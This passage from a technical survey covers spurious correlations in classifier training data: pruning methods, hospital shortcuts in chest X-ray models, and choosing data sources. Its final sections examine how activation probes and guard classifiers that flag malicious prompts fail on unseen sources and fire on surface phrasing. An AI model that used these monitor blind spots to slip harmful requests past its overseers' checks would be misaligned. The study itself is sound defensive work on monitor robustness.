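This procedure would backfire on Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and waterbirds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training images, so the matching images are mostly easy, and the hardest images include many of the mismatched ones that could train a model to ignore the background. For Waterbirds and the original MultiNLI, where negation words often accompany contradictions, Mulchandani and Kim used group labels to remove the hardest examples only from the groups in which the cue agreed with the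 label, which is equivalent to removing the 270 texts.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Standard training | After pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Worst group | 74.8% | 90.9% |
| Waterbirds | Average | 98.1% | 92.5% |
| MultiNLI | Worst group | 65.9% | 75.9% |
| MultiNLI | Average | 82.8% | 81.1% |

Some of the gain on Waterbirds may come from class balance, because the pruning also made both classes the same size. Other methods that used group labels did about as well. One reached 90.3% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group, and another, which keeps all the data and emphasizes the groups with the highest error, reached 77.7% on MultiNLI. Pruning is therefore a simple alternative to those methods when group labels are available, but it isn't clearly more accurate.

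### Keeping the hardest examples

Dharmasiri and colleagues studied coresets, which are small subsets meant to replace a full dataset. They used ten datasets, five difficulty scores and five ways of selecting examples: the hardest, the easiest, those nearest the median, a sample spread across the range of difficulty, and a random sample. They kept the classes as equal in size as the data allowed and trained every model for the same number of steps.

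To measure how strongly a cue is tied to a label, they divide the share of a class that has the cue by the share of the whole dataset that has it:

$$B(y,a) = \frac{P(a \mid y)}{P(a)}$$

For a class *y* and a cue *a*, the ratio is the share of the class that has the cue divided by the share of the whole dataset that has it. A dataset's bias level is the largest such ratio. In Waterbirds, 95% of waterbirds but only about 26% of all birds appear on water, which gives a bias level of 3.67. A level of 1 would mean the cue carries no information about the label.

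Subsets chosen by EL2N differed in bias much more than subsets chosen by an embedding-based score. In UrbanCars-C, where a nearby object is a spurious cue to whether a car is urban or rural, a random 10% of the data had a bias level of 1.92, the hardest 10% by EL2N had 1.54, and the easiest 10% had 2.0. Every subset chosen by the embedding-based score had a level of 1.92 or 1.93. Embedding-based selection is therefore less likely to strengthen a spurious correlation by accident, or to weaken one.

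Keeping the hardest examples by EL2N often gave better worst-group accuracy than keeping a random sample, but rarely when the subset was very small. The hardest examples did better on only two of the ten datasets with 5% of the data, on six with either 10% or 40%, and on five with 60%. The gains could be large. On Waterbirds, the hardest 40% gave 74.6% worst-group accuracy, while a random 40% gave 58.2%.

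The most relevant dataset for safety classifiers is CivilComments, a set of online comments labeled toxic or neutral, where the spurious cue is again the mention of certain identities. The table gives worst-group accuracy for a random sample and for the four ways of selecting by EL2N:

| Examples kept | 5% | 10% | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 66.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% | 72.4% |
| Hardest | 7.2% | 5.0% | 63.0% | 55.4% |
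| Spread over difficulty | 15.9% | 18.7% | 51.7% | 53.7% |
| Nearest the median | 58.0% | 80.6% | 63.9% | 55.5% |
| Easiest | 29.6% | 34.8% | 43.2% | 57.3% |

Random selection did better in 15 of the 16 comparisons. The exception was the median policy at 10%, which beat random selection by 2.7 points. That difference could be due to chance, since the results for random selection varied by more than this from one size to the next and the table gives no margins of error.

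A developer who chose training data by average accuracy would have made the wrong choice. Training on the hardest 60% of comments gave an average accuracy of 92.1%, compared with 90.1% for a random 60%, but worst-group accuracy was 17 points lower. Training on the hardest 10% gave an average accuracy of 10.0%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. A classifier can score that low only if it has learned some relation backwards, as in the two-source example. Mislabeled comments could also cause this, because a model that has learned the usual relation gives them high EL2N scores.

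Low measured bias did not guarantee robustness. Dharmasiri and colleagues built subsets of Waterbirds and UrbanCars-C with equal numbers of examples from each group, which kept bias levels equal, and varied only how difficult the examples within each group were. In small subsets, choosing the hardest examples from every group gave comparable or worse worst-group accuracy than choosing at random. On CivilComments, even randomly chosen group-balanced subsets did worse than random subsets without balancing at three of the four subset sizes.

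Dharmasiri and colleagues suggest that developers who don't know the cue favor hard examples, but only in a subset large enough to perform at least as well as a random one of the same size. In some small subsets where keeping the hardest examples failed badly, leaving out the top 3% by score helped. The case for favoring hard examples is weak for text, since keeping the hardest 40% also did worse than random selection on MultiNLI, the only other text dataset (46.0% versus 60.5%).

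### Weak and dominant cues

The two sets of advice may conflict because "hard" means something different when the cue is dominant. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, analyze when this happens. Let β<sub>s</sub> and β<sub>c</sub> be the strengths of the spurious and core features, and α the share of examples in which the cue agrees with the label. The cue dominates early training if

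$$\beta_s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c$$

Fazla and Hashemi prove, for an idealized kind of network, that when a cue is strong enough relative to the core feature, the expected loss early in training is below ln 2 (the loss from giving each label a probability of one half) on examples that fit the cue and above ln 2 on those that contradict it. EL2N then mainly separates examples by the cue, and the hardest examples are the ones that contradict it, so keeping them weakens the shortcut. If the cue agrees with the label in 95% of examples, it needs to be only 1.11 times as strong as the core feature, but at 60% it must be more than five times as strong.

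When the cue is weak, an example's EL2N difficulty score depends mainly on the core feature. Examples with and without the cue occur at every level of difficulty, so removing the hardest examples also removes those in which the network would have relied on the cue. Few of the removed examples are exceptions that the model needs.

Mulchandani and Kim confirmed part of this explanation by planting cues of two strengths in CIFAR-10. The stronger cue misled the network on 58.0% of the relevant test images, and almost all the training images containing it were in the easier half. The weaker cue misled the network on 13.8%, and the training images containing it were spread evenly over the range of difficulty. But they did not compare removing the hardest images with keeping them at each strength, which would have been the direct test.

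Dharmasiri and colleagues' ten datasets allow a rougher check. Keeping the hardest 40% of examples did worse than random selection on three datasets with fairly low bias levels: CivilComments (1.45), CelebA hair color (1.62) and MultiNLI (2.28). It did better than random selection on Waterbirds (3.67) and on a set of colored digits (10.38). On CelebA hair color, keeping the *easiest* 40% raised worst-group accuracy from 58.9% to 79.0%, consistent with Mulchandani and Kim's result on other CelebA labels.

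Some results don't fit this explanation. MetaShift, a set of cats and dogs with indoor and outdoor backgrounds, has the lowest bias level (1.41), yet keeping its hardest 40% helped. With 60% of the data, keeping the hardest examples lost on the two datasets with the highest bias levels. The bias level is an imperfect measure of dominance because it ignores how easily a network can detect the cue. The explanation is plausible and has some support, but a developer can't yet use it to predict reliably which policy will work on a new dataset. It also doesn't account for examples that are hard because their labels are wrong.

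### Scoring the cue and the core feature separately

A single score would combine the difficulty of the dominant cue with that of the core feature, so Fazla and Hashemi compute a separate score for each. They first train a network that gives extra weight to examples that are already easy for it, which makes it concentrate on the cue. They then train a second network, adding the logarithm of the first network's probabilities to the second network's outputs. The first network already supplies whatever the cue can predict, so the second has to learn from the core feature. Each score is the average loss of the corresponding network over its training.

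The method starts with examples on which the first network does badly, because these tend to contradict the cue. It fills the rest of the subset with examples that fit the cue, mainly those whose core feature is easy. When the subset is very small, it instead samples the cue-fitting examples from the whole range of difficulty to preserve variety. No step requires group labels.

Fazla and Hashemi tested the method on four image datasets, with these worst-group accuracies:

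| Dataset | All data | Random 10% | Hardest 10% by EL2N | 10% chosen by two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 81.2% | 62.2% | 88.1% | 91.9% |
| Colored digits | 56.6% | 1.8% | 52.7% | 83.4% |
| MetaShift | 73.2% | 66.0% | 35.2% | 79.4% |
| UrbanCars-B | 66.0% | 51.1% | 28.5% | 84.3% |

Pruning with the two scores gave the best result each time, though average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 98.0% to 92.8%. Random pruning to 10% reduced worst-group accuracy on every dataset, so the benefit came from the choice of examples. The method depends on a cue that networks learn before the core feature. If the cue were as weak as the eyeglasses in CelebA, the first network would probably learn the core feature too, and the two scores would no longer separate the two kinds of difficulty.

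### Removing examples by their effect on other examples

Difficulty is only an indirect sign that an example does harm. Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, estimate the harm directly with data attribution, which traces a model's predictions back to its training examples. For each validation example *z* and training example *i*, they estimate τ(*z*)<sub>*i*</sub>, the amount by which including *i* in training raises the model's confidence in the correct label for *z*. Averaging over the validation examples in group *g* gives τ(*g*)<sub>*i*</sub>. They then combine the groups, giving more weight to those with a higher loss ℓ<sub>*g*</sub>:

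$$A_i = \frac{\sum_g e^{\ell_g}\,\tau(g)_i}{\sum_g e^{\ell_g}}$$

and remove every training example with a negative *A*<sub>*i*</sub>. Suppose a monitor has a loss of 2.0 on harmless texts with alarming words and 0.5 on all other texts. The two groups get weights of 0.82 and 0.18. A training text with an effect of −0.3 on the first group and +0.5 on the second has a score of about −0.15, so the developer removes it even though it helps with most inputs.

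| Dataset | Standard training | Group-balanced subset | D3M |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, age | 56.7% | 68.5% | 75.6% |
| CelebA, blond hair | 45.9% | 88.3% | 90.0% |
| Waterbirds | 57.9% | 85.5% | 87.2% |
| MultiNLI | 67.2% | 67.8% | 76.0% |

D3M had higher worst-group accuracy than undersampling on all four datasets. For the age classifier, balancing removed 2.4 times as many examples as D3M. On MultiNLI, balancing the groups barely helped, while choosing individual examples added almost 9 points. These gains are hard to compare with those in other papers because standard training on Waterbirds gave 57.9% in the D3M paper, 74.8% for Mulchandani and Kim, and 81.2% for Fazla and Hashemi, who balanced the classes.

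D3M needs group labels only for the validation set. A developer could label a few hundred validation texts as "harmless but alarming" much more easily than an entire training set. But the method corrects only for groups the developer has included, and it takes a lot of compute. Jain and colleagues typically train 100 models, each on half the data, to estimate each training example's effect. A variant that infers the groups from these effects reached 75.0% on MultiNLI and 81.0% on Waterbirds.

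### Random removal with a quota for each class

In *DRoP*, Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2024) argue that choosing individual examples is often unnecessary. They mainly studied differences in accuracy between classes and found that established pruning methods could make these differences much larger. One method with good average accuracy on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, removed some classes entirely when it kept 10% of the images.

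DRoP sets a quota for each class and removes examples at random within it. If *d* is the share of the dataset to keep and *r*<sub>*k*</sub> is the accuracy of a preliminary model on class *k*, the share of that class to keep is

$$d_k = d\,\frac{1-r_k}{Z}$$

where *Z* is the average error over the training set, with each class weighted by its size. Suppose a preliminary classifier is right on 90% of harmless texts and 60% of harmful ones, and the classes are equally large. To keep half the data, the developer would keep 20% of the harmless texts and 80% of the harmful ones. If a quota exceeds 100%, the developer keeps the whole class and divides the remainder among the others.

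Removing half of CIFAR-100 in this way raised accuracy on the worst class from 35.8% to 45.4% and lowered average accuracy by less than 6 points. Keeping all the data and giving more weight to classes with more errors raised worst-class accuracy by only 5.7 points.

Vysogorets and colleagues explain the advantage of random removal with two classes whose examples follow bell curves, one twice as wide as the other. With equal numbers of examples, the boundary with the lowest average error misclassifies 4.8% of the narrow class and 12.1% of the wide one. If the developer randomly keeps twice as many examples from the wide class, the boundary moves and both error rates become 9.1%. A method that removes the most typical examples also discards more of the narrow class, but it changes the shape of both curves and the boundary barely moves. In experiments, using a difficulty score only to set how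 many examples to keep from each class, then choosing those examples at random, often gave better worst-class accuracy than choosing them by score.

Vysogorets and colleagues also applied DRoP's quotas to groups, which raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds but again requires group labels. If a cue cuts across classes and the developer has no labels for it, class quotas don't change the spurious correlation within each class.

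### Deleting examples after training

All these pruning methods require training a new model on the reduced dataset. A developer who discovers a few bad examples later may prefer to correct the existing model. Yang and colleagues tested two ways to do this on networks that had learned the noise pattern from 3 to 100 examples. The first continued training without those examples for another 70 epochs, the same length as the original training. The second used a formula to estimate how the network's weights would have differed without them.

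Neither removed the shortcut. On all three datasets, the pattern affected the corrected networks about as much as the original ones. In continued training, the network starts from weights that already respond to the pattern, and the remaining images don't contain it, so they do little to change that response. Stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or noise added to the inputs during the original training reduced the shortcut but did not eliminate it.

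Retraining from scratch is different because the new network gets no examples linking the pattern to the label. Retraining takes little time for an activation probe but can be expensive for a large guard model, so a developer has more reason to look for such examples before training a guard model.

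## Studies that add or remove whole data sources

Developers often choose whole datasets to train on and seldom look at individual examples. They must decide whether to merge a second dataset into the one they have. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from medicine, where each hospital is a separate source.

### One hospital or two

In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used four public collections of chest X-rays, with 100,000 to 243,000 images each. They defined nine yes-or-no labels, such as pneumonia, cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) and "no finding". For each label, they trained one neural network on a single hospital's images and another on the same images plus a second hospital's. With 12 ordered pairs of collections and nine labels, they made 108 comparisons, each with three training runs.

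Compton and colleagues tested both networks on the same images from both hospitals. They divided the images into four groups, patients with and without the condition at each hospital, and recorded each network's accuracy on its worst group. The larger training set had an advantage on this test because only it included images from the second hospital. Even so, adding those images lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 comparisons, or 43%.

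Adding the second hospital's data also increased the number of training images. When Compton and colleagues randomly discarded images until the combined set was as small as the original, the share of comparisons with a decline rose to 51%. At a fixed size, therefore, adding the second hospital's data hurt about as often as it helped.

The collections differ in how common each disease is, and the one that did harm most often, NIH, has the lowest rates of both diseases shown here:

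| | MIMIC | CheXpert | NIH | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images with pneumonia | 6.8% | 2.4% | 1.3% | 4.8% |
| Images with cardiomegaly | 17.1% | 12.4% | 2.5% | 9.2% |
| Comparisons that got worse when this collection was added | 33% | 37% | 59% | 44% |

### How the hospital became a shortcut

A network can learn that pneumonia is rarer at NIH than in MIMIC only if its training set includes images from both. The odds of pneumonia are about 5.5 times as high in MIMIC as in NIH, so the best predictor for the pooled data needs 5.5 times as much evidence from an NIH image before it diagnoses pneumonia. This raises average accuracy as long as the disease rates stay the same, but the network misses more of the NIH patients who have pneumonia.

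To check whether their networks did this, Compton and colleagues divided the patients in another way. The "shortcut group" contains patients whose hospital alone suggests the right label, namely MIMIC patients with pneumonia and NIH patients without it, and the "leftover group" contains everyone else. A network that gets better at reading lungs should not lose accuracy on either group, while one that uses the hospital should gain accuracy on the shortcut group and lose it on the leftover group. Of the 47 comparisons that got worse, 37 showed this gain and loss. A general reluctance to diagnose disease is a less natural explanation, because it would lower accuracy on sick patients and raise it on healthy ones, and each group contains both.

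In 44 of the 47 comparisons that got worse, the worst of the four original groups was part of the leftover group. This is weaker evidence, because the same was true in 48 of the 61 comparisons that did not get worse.

The hospital is easy to recognize from an X-ray. Compton and colleagues trained a linear classifier, like an activation probe, on the internal activations of their disease networks. It distinguished the hospitals almost perfectly, even those the network had never trained on, but identified the disease correctly only 70–80% of the time. An 8-by-8-pixel square from the center of the image was enough to separate MIMIC and CheXpert from NIH and PadChest with 99.6% accuracy. Networks trained on images from only one hospital also carried this information, so its presence doesn't prove that a network uses it to diagnose disease. The comparison of shortcut and leftover groups is better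 evidence that it does.

Adding data from a second hospital almost always helped with cardiomegaly and often hurt with pneumonia, although the rates of both diseases vary widely between hospitals. Compton and colleagues suggest that this is because cardiomegaly is easier to see. Median worst-group accuracy was 36% for cardiomegaly and 16% for pneumonia, so a network gains more from using the hospital as a cue when it looks for pneumonia. This agrees with the earlier log-odds calculation, in which a strong enough core feature outweighs the source. But hospitals may also label the two diseases differently, and the study did not test which explanation is right.

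Whether adding a source helps can also depend on the measure. According to Compton and colleagues, a 2018 study of pneumonia detectors by Zech and colleagues found that training on two sources improved average accuracy and AUROC. Those measures can rise while one group does worse, so both results can be true.

### Balancing the hospitals, and the question of cause

If a difference in disease rates creates the shortcut, making the rates equal should remove it. Compton and colleagues discarded healthy patients from the hospital with the lower rate until both rates matched. For pneumonia in MIMIC and NIH, this would mean discarding about 91,000 of NIH's 113,000 images.

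Balancing raised worst-group accuracy in 45 of the 47 comparisons where adding the second hospital's data had hurt, but the balanced pair beat the single hospital in only 33 of those. Where adding the second hospital's data had helped, balancing made the result worse in 26 of 61 comparisons, partly because balancing discards data. Balancing lowered accuracy in 27% of all comparisons, but in only 16% when the balanced and unbalanced sets were the same size.

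Balancing can also leave part of the shortcut in place. It makes hospital and disease independent across the whole pool, but they can still be related among images that look alike. Suppose a pale patch can come from a disease or from the scanner at hospital B. Among images with the patch, those from hospital A are more likely to show the disease, so the hospital still helps to predict it. Theory that Compton and colleagues draw on implies that balancing can fail when the image doesn't fully reveal the hospital. Their data support this only weakly, because the evidence comes from one disease. Balancing failed most often for atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), and the hospital was also hardest to recognize from the activations of the atelectasis networks, at 93% accuracy instead of 99%.

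Compton and colleagues trained networks with and without the second hospital's data, so they could measure the effect of adding it, apart from random variation between training runs. It is harder to tell which property of the hospital caused the effect, because a new hospital differs in its scanners, patients and labeling habits as well as its disease rate. The success of balancing doesn't identify the cause either, because balancing also raises the share of sick patients in the pool, from 5.1% to 6.8% in the MIMIC and NIH example. That increase alone could make a network diagnose pneumonia more readily and miss fewer cases. A cleaner experiment would hold constant the number of images and the share of sick patients, and vary only how many of the sick patients come from each hospital.

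Comparisons between published models are even weaker evidence. If a guard model trained on three sources does better than one trained on thirty, the cause could be the number of sources, but the developers probably also chose different base models, label definitions and training methods.

### Choosing which source to add

Some developers need a classifier for only one setting but have too little data from it, so they want to add outside data. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, studied this case with models that predict deaths in intensive care. They used data from 12 American hospitals, with 1,500 patients from each for training and 400 for testing. Adding one hospital's data raised AUROC by 0.08 at a second hospital and lowered it by 0.01 at a third.

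They model the choice as a trade-off between the amount of data and its distance from the target. Let δ₁ be the divergence (a measure of the difference between two distributions) between the developer's own data and the test data, and δ₂ the divergence between the outside source and the test data. If divergences combined in proportion to the amounts of data, a training set of *n* examples, *n*₁ of them the developer's own, would have a divergence of

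$$\delta = \frac{n_1}{n}\,\delta_1 + \left(1-\frac{n_1}{n}\right)\delta_2$$

If a developer combines 1,500 of its own examples, at a divergence of 0 from the test data, with 4,500 outside examples at 0.4, the pool's divergence is the weighted average, 0.3. Real divergences don't combine so simply, but Shen and colleagues prove that adding a source moves the pool away from the test data whenever the source is farther from the test data than the enlarged pool is, by a sufficient margin. A theorem from earlier work gives an upper limit on test error that rises with the divergence. The error itself may not rise with the limit, and the limit has no term for the benefit of extra examples. The model therefore explains how added data can do harm but doesn't predict when the harm exceeds the benefit.

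*The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022) reports that, on several image datasets, adding a small number of examples from another distribution reduced error on the target task, but adding a larger number from that distribution increased it.

Whether adding a data source hurts a model depends on where the developer plans to use the model. Shen and colleagues trained models to predict income level from census data, using 4,000 examples from South Dakota, and then added 12,000 from California. Accuracy on South Dakotans fell by 2.5 to 3.5 percentage points for four of the five kinds of model. But on a test set that mixed the available sources, accuracy rose, for example from 76.8% to 78.4% for logistic regression.

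Shen and colleagues recommend choosing among candidate sources by training a simple classifier to distinguish each candidate's records from the target's. The classifier estimates the probability that each of the candidate's records came from the candidate, and the average of these probabilities is the candidate's score. A score near 0.5 means the two sources look alike, and a score near 1 means they are easy to tell apart. Scores from 100 records correlated at 0.97 with scores from 2,000, so a developer can compute the score before paying for the full dataset.

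At one hospital, a model trained only on the hospital's own data had an AUROC of 0.842. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised it to 0.855, adding the three least similar lowered it to 0.826, and adding a mixture of all the hospitals left it at 0.842. The score used to measure similarity is only a rough guide. Across all pairs of hospitals, its correlation with the change in AUROC from training on one and testing on the other was −0.30, so it accounts for about 9% of the variation in that change. Differences in the patients' age, sex and race did not correlate significantly with the change.

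Choosing sources by the score also doesn't ensure good accuracy for small groups. At the hospital where the three similar sources raised AUROC, they lowered accuracy for the racial group with the lowest accuracy from 75% to 50%. At another hospital they raised it from 58% to 83%. Shen and colleagues attribute the decline to small samples, so neither change is reliable. For a monitor, the score is also sensitive to formatting, as the overlap measure is.

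### Detectors that gained from more sources

The evidence on text is more favorable to broader training data, though few studies isolate the effect of adding one source. In their survey *Defining, Understanding, and Detecting Online Toxicity*, Shahi and Majchrzak (2025) report that merging datasets can improve classifiers, but they call for more systematic tests of adding a second dataset to the first.

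The largest recent test is by Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026), in *From Specialization to Generalization*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on 36 combined English hate-speech datasets, about 650,000 examples in all. For comparison, they trained the same model separately on each dataset used for testing. The pooled model did better on 14 of 17 tasks, with an average score of 70.3 against 68.0 (mostly F1). Pooling did little harm, possibly because each dataset kept its own labels. The model received a question that named the relevant categories, so it did not have to treat "hateful", "offensive" and "toxic" as the same category.

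The pool included training data from every test dataset. When Edman and colleagues left out the dataset they were testing on, the average score fell to 56.4, still above the model's 50.4 before any hate-speech training. On 6 of the 17 tasks, the model did worse after training on the other datasets than with no hate-speech training. Three of those six tasks were to decide whether an offensive text had a target. About half the texts had one in one dataset, compared with 85% and 88% in the other two, much as disease rates differed between hospitals. Edman and colleagues suspect that the datasets' creators collected or labeled the texts differently.

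Training data from many sources can still be narrow in language. All 36 datasets are in English, and full training lowered the model's classification scores in other languages below those of the untrained model. A version trained on only 1,000 examples from each dataset, which gave it less opportunity to specialize in English, remained competitive with the untrained model in those languages.

These experiments compare the pool with single datasets or with no training, so they don't show whether a few well-chosen datasets would have done as well. *Breaking the Generator Barrier* (2026) better isolates the effect of the number of sources. It studies the detection of AI-written text, including text from generators absent from training. The training set always had 12,000 examples, drawn from two, three, four or five families of generators. The paper's detector improved consistently as the number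 of families rose. On text from one unseen family, its lead over a standard classifier grew from 0.3% with two families to 5.1% with five.

Every generator supplies examples of the same class, machine-written text, so adding one makes the quirks of any single generator less useful for identifying that class. By contrast, adding a hospital with a different disease rate makes the quirks of each hospital's data more useful for predicting disease.

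Two studies of deepfake detection using the huge ScaleDF collection suggest that how a developer adds a source matters as much as its size. *Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026) added about 14 million ScaleDF samples to 2.3 million existing ones, and detection performance fell by a relative 4.9%. *The Alpha Blending Hypothesis* (2026) took only 25,000 real images from 50 ScaleDF domains and created one artificial fake from each by blending. Although this training set had no actual deepfakes, the resulting detector reached an average AUROC of 91.3% on other datasets and beat leading methods trained on a standard deepfake collection. Most of the gain came from the first 5,000 real images.

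The two studies used different models and tests, so their results are not directly comparable. But the smaller training set combined a broad range of real images with fakes that each differed only narrowly from their real counterparts, as matched pairs do. Each domain supplied equal numbers of real and fake images, so a model could not use the domain to predict the label.

### Data for pre-training and data for the classifier

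Developers train most modern monitors in two stages. In pre-training, a network learns general features from a very large body of data that usually has no connection to the monitor's task. Developers then fit a classifier with labeled examples, either by fine-tuning the whole network or by training a small probe on its activations. The case for broad data is stronger in pre-training, though even then adding sources doesn't always help.

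Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, compared six sources of pre-training data, including Wikipedia, Reddit and the photo agency Shutterstock, for CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions and can then classify images without further training. They measured effective robustness, which is how far a model's accuracy on shifted data exceeds the level predicted from its accuracy on ordinary data. No source was best on all the shifted data. Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches, while Reddit gave the most robustness on photographs of objects in unusual positions.

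Mixing sources diluted these strengths instead of combining them. When Nguyen and colleagues trained on 7.5 million images from each of two sources, effective robustness fell between the levels that 15 million images from either source gave alone, and it stayed there when they used all 30 million. They prove the same result for a simple linear model, in which training on pooled data produces an average of the classifiers that each source would produce separately. This dilution can occur without a shortcut, as long as one source suits the test better than another. Developers should therefore favor the source that gives the most robustness to the shift they expect, but may prefer a mixture if they don't know which shift to expect.

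Effective robustness excludes ordinary gains in accuracy, so more data can still improve a model on both kinds of test. Researchers disagree about whether variety or quantity matters more in pre-training. Nguyen and colleagues cite Fang and colleagues, who attribute CLIP's robustness mainly to the diversity of its data. Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* (2023). They fine-tuned networks to identify animals in photographs from automatic cameras, then tested them on photographs from cameras in new places.

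In those experiments, the number of pre-training images mattered most. Pre-training on 25,000 images noticeably improved robustness, even though the fine-tuning set was about five times larger. Pre-training on 5,000 gave almost no benefit. With the total number of images fixed, using four times as many classes was no better than using four times as many images per class. Pre-training on objects gave the same effective robustness as pre-training on animals. Computer-generated fractals helped less than photographs, so resemblance to natural images did matter. Most of this evidence comes from the one wildlife task, and Ramanujan and colleagues note that pre-training doesn't help in this way on some other tasks, such as classifying satellite images.

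Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, offer an explanation for this unevenness. Pre-training helps a model with inputs unlike any in the classifier's training data, but it doesn't correct a bias within that data. They prove this for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. If training starts from the weights **w**<sub>init</sub>, it ends at

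$$\hat{\mathbf{w}} = \mathbf{w}^{*} + P_{\perp}\mathbf{w}_{\text{init}}$$

where **w**\* depends only on the classifier's training data and *P*<sub>⊥</sub> keeps the part of the initial weights that lies in directions the data doesn't cover. If all the training photographs show daylight, for example, fine-tuning leaves the model's response to darkness as pre-training set it. But if the photographs contain a spurious correlation, the model learns the same response to it from any starting point.

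Experiments with larger networks gave mostly similar results. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tinted photographs so that the tint predicted the label in training but not in the test. Pre-trained networks were hardly more robust to this change than networks trained from scratch, but they were much more robust when the tint appeared only in the test.

This suggests that a classifier built on a broadly pre-trained network can learn from a narrow set, provided the set is free of bias. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on hair color in CelebA, where 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond. They paired photographs of women with copies edited to have the opposite hair color, for a total of 64 images. A pre-trained CLIP model fine-tuned on these images was accurate and far more robust than the same model fine-tuned on all of CelebA. It also worked on men, although the 64 images included none.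 Networks without pre-training needed many more edited images to reach similar accuracy and generalized less well from women to men.

The classifier's training set was small, covered a narrow topic and had little irrelevant variation, but the model had already learned from a very broad collection what men and women look like. Activation probes and guard models built on language models start with a similar advantage. However, hair color is easy to isolate, because an editor can change it without changing the rest of the picture. Rewriting a harmful reply as a harmless one usually also changes its vocabulary and level of detail.

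## Harmful-content classifiers tested on unseen sources and retrained on different data

Developers of harmful-text classifiers usually pool public collections of prompts and test the classifier on other prompts from the same pool. Fomin measured how much such a test overstates performance on a new source, using linear activation probes that separate malicious prompts from benign ones. The probes were trained on the benchmark of 18 collections described earlier, which holds about 105,000 prompts.

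### Random splits and left-out sources

Fomin first split the pooled prompts at random into five parts and tested each part with a probe trained on the other four. Fomin then ran a leave-one-source-out test, counting two closely related collections as one. The probes read the activations of four language models, with these AUROCs:

| Language model | Random split | Source left out |
|---|---|---|
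| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the chance that a random malicious prompt scores below a random benign one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Some of this rise may come from the calculation, because the 8.8% comes from comparing prompts scored by 17 different probes, whose scores may not be on the same scale. But accuracy on individual collections fell too. On one collection of half attacks and half harmless prompts, the Llama probe was right 94.5% of the time when its training data included other prompts from that collection, and 69.1% when it did not. For the Enron emails, the figures were 99.2% and 82.6%. On another mixed collection, accuracy fell by only 1.2 points.

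The single-label collections don't account for the whole gap, which still averaged 12.5 points on five collections that contain substantial shares of both labels. Results also differed widely between collections of the same kind. The Llama probe caught 90.8% of the harmful requests in AdvBench when Fomin left that collection out of training, but only 42.8% of those in HarmBench.

### Tracing shortcuts to their sources

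A low score on a new source doesn't prove that a probe relied on a shortcut, since the source may contain a kind of attack the probe has never met. Fomin therefore looked at which parts of the probe depended on particular sources. This required a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts activations into a long list of features, most of them zero for any one text and each ideally corresponding to a single concept. A probe trained on these features gives feature *j* a weight *w*<sub>j</sub>. If *w*<sub>j</sub><sup>(−i)</sup> is its weight when source *i* is left out, the feature's retention is

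$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

A retention near 1 means the feature keeps nearly all its weight whichever source is left out. One feature kept only 3% of its weight when Fomin left out a single collection.

Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By this rule, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights (28%) were shortcuts in Llama-3.1-8B, and 22 of 50 were in Gemma-3-27B. The results depend heavily on the cutoff. For Llama, a cutoff of 0.3 gives 14% and a cutoff of 0.7 gives 56%. Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts were much more active on malicious prompts than on benign ones, so checking only whether a feature correlates with the label would have missed them. A feature can also have low retention without being a shortcut. If only one source contains a certain type of attack, a feature that correctly detects that attack will lose its weight when that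 source is left out.

Deleting the 14 features hardly changed the AUROC, because other features could replace them, so Fomin does not claim that these shortcuts cause the gap. Seven standard remedies also failed to close it. The least successful removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the source. This lowered accuracy on left-out sources by 1.75 points on average, raising detection by 21.4 points on one collection of attacks and lowering it by 34.4 on another. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. Information about source and harm seems to overlap in the activations, so removing one also removes some of the other.

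Giving more weight to small collections lowered accuracy by up to one percentage point, and balancing the labels made no difference. Reweighting relies on examples that contradict the shortcut, but the eleven single-label collections contain none.

### What the probes respond to

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained each probe on one collection of harmful prompts and one of harmless prompts. The training data came from few sources, but a probe could still learn shortcuts from it in the same way as from SafeThinker's training data. Accuracy exceeded 98% on new prompts from the same two collections.

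Wang and colleagues then tested probes on three unseen collections. Each probe had been trained on Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, and one of two harmful collections. Across seven language models, the probes accepted 79% to 95% of Dolly's harmless prompts but caught only 0% to 31% of HarmBench's harmful ones and 0% to 43% of AdvBench's. The form of the prompts may explain the errors. Alpaca consists mostly of commands, while one of the harmful training collections consists of questions. A probe that had learned to separate commands from questions would classify AdvBench's prompts, which are commands, as harmless.

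In a more controlled experiment, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something innocent but keep the prompt's form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts as malicious, depending on the language model and the training data. GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless prompts so that they no longer followed the pattern of the originals. For AdvBench and Llama-3.1-8B, the share that the probe correctly classified as harmless rose from 20.6% to 96.0%, and it reached at least 82.7% in all six combinations of model and collection. Both versions of the prompts were harmless, so the phrasing must have caused most of the false alarms.

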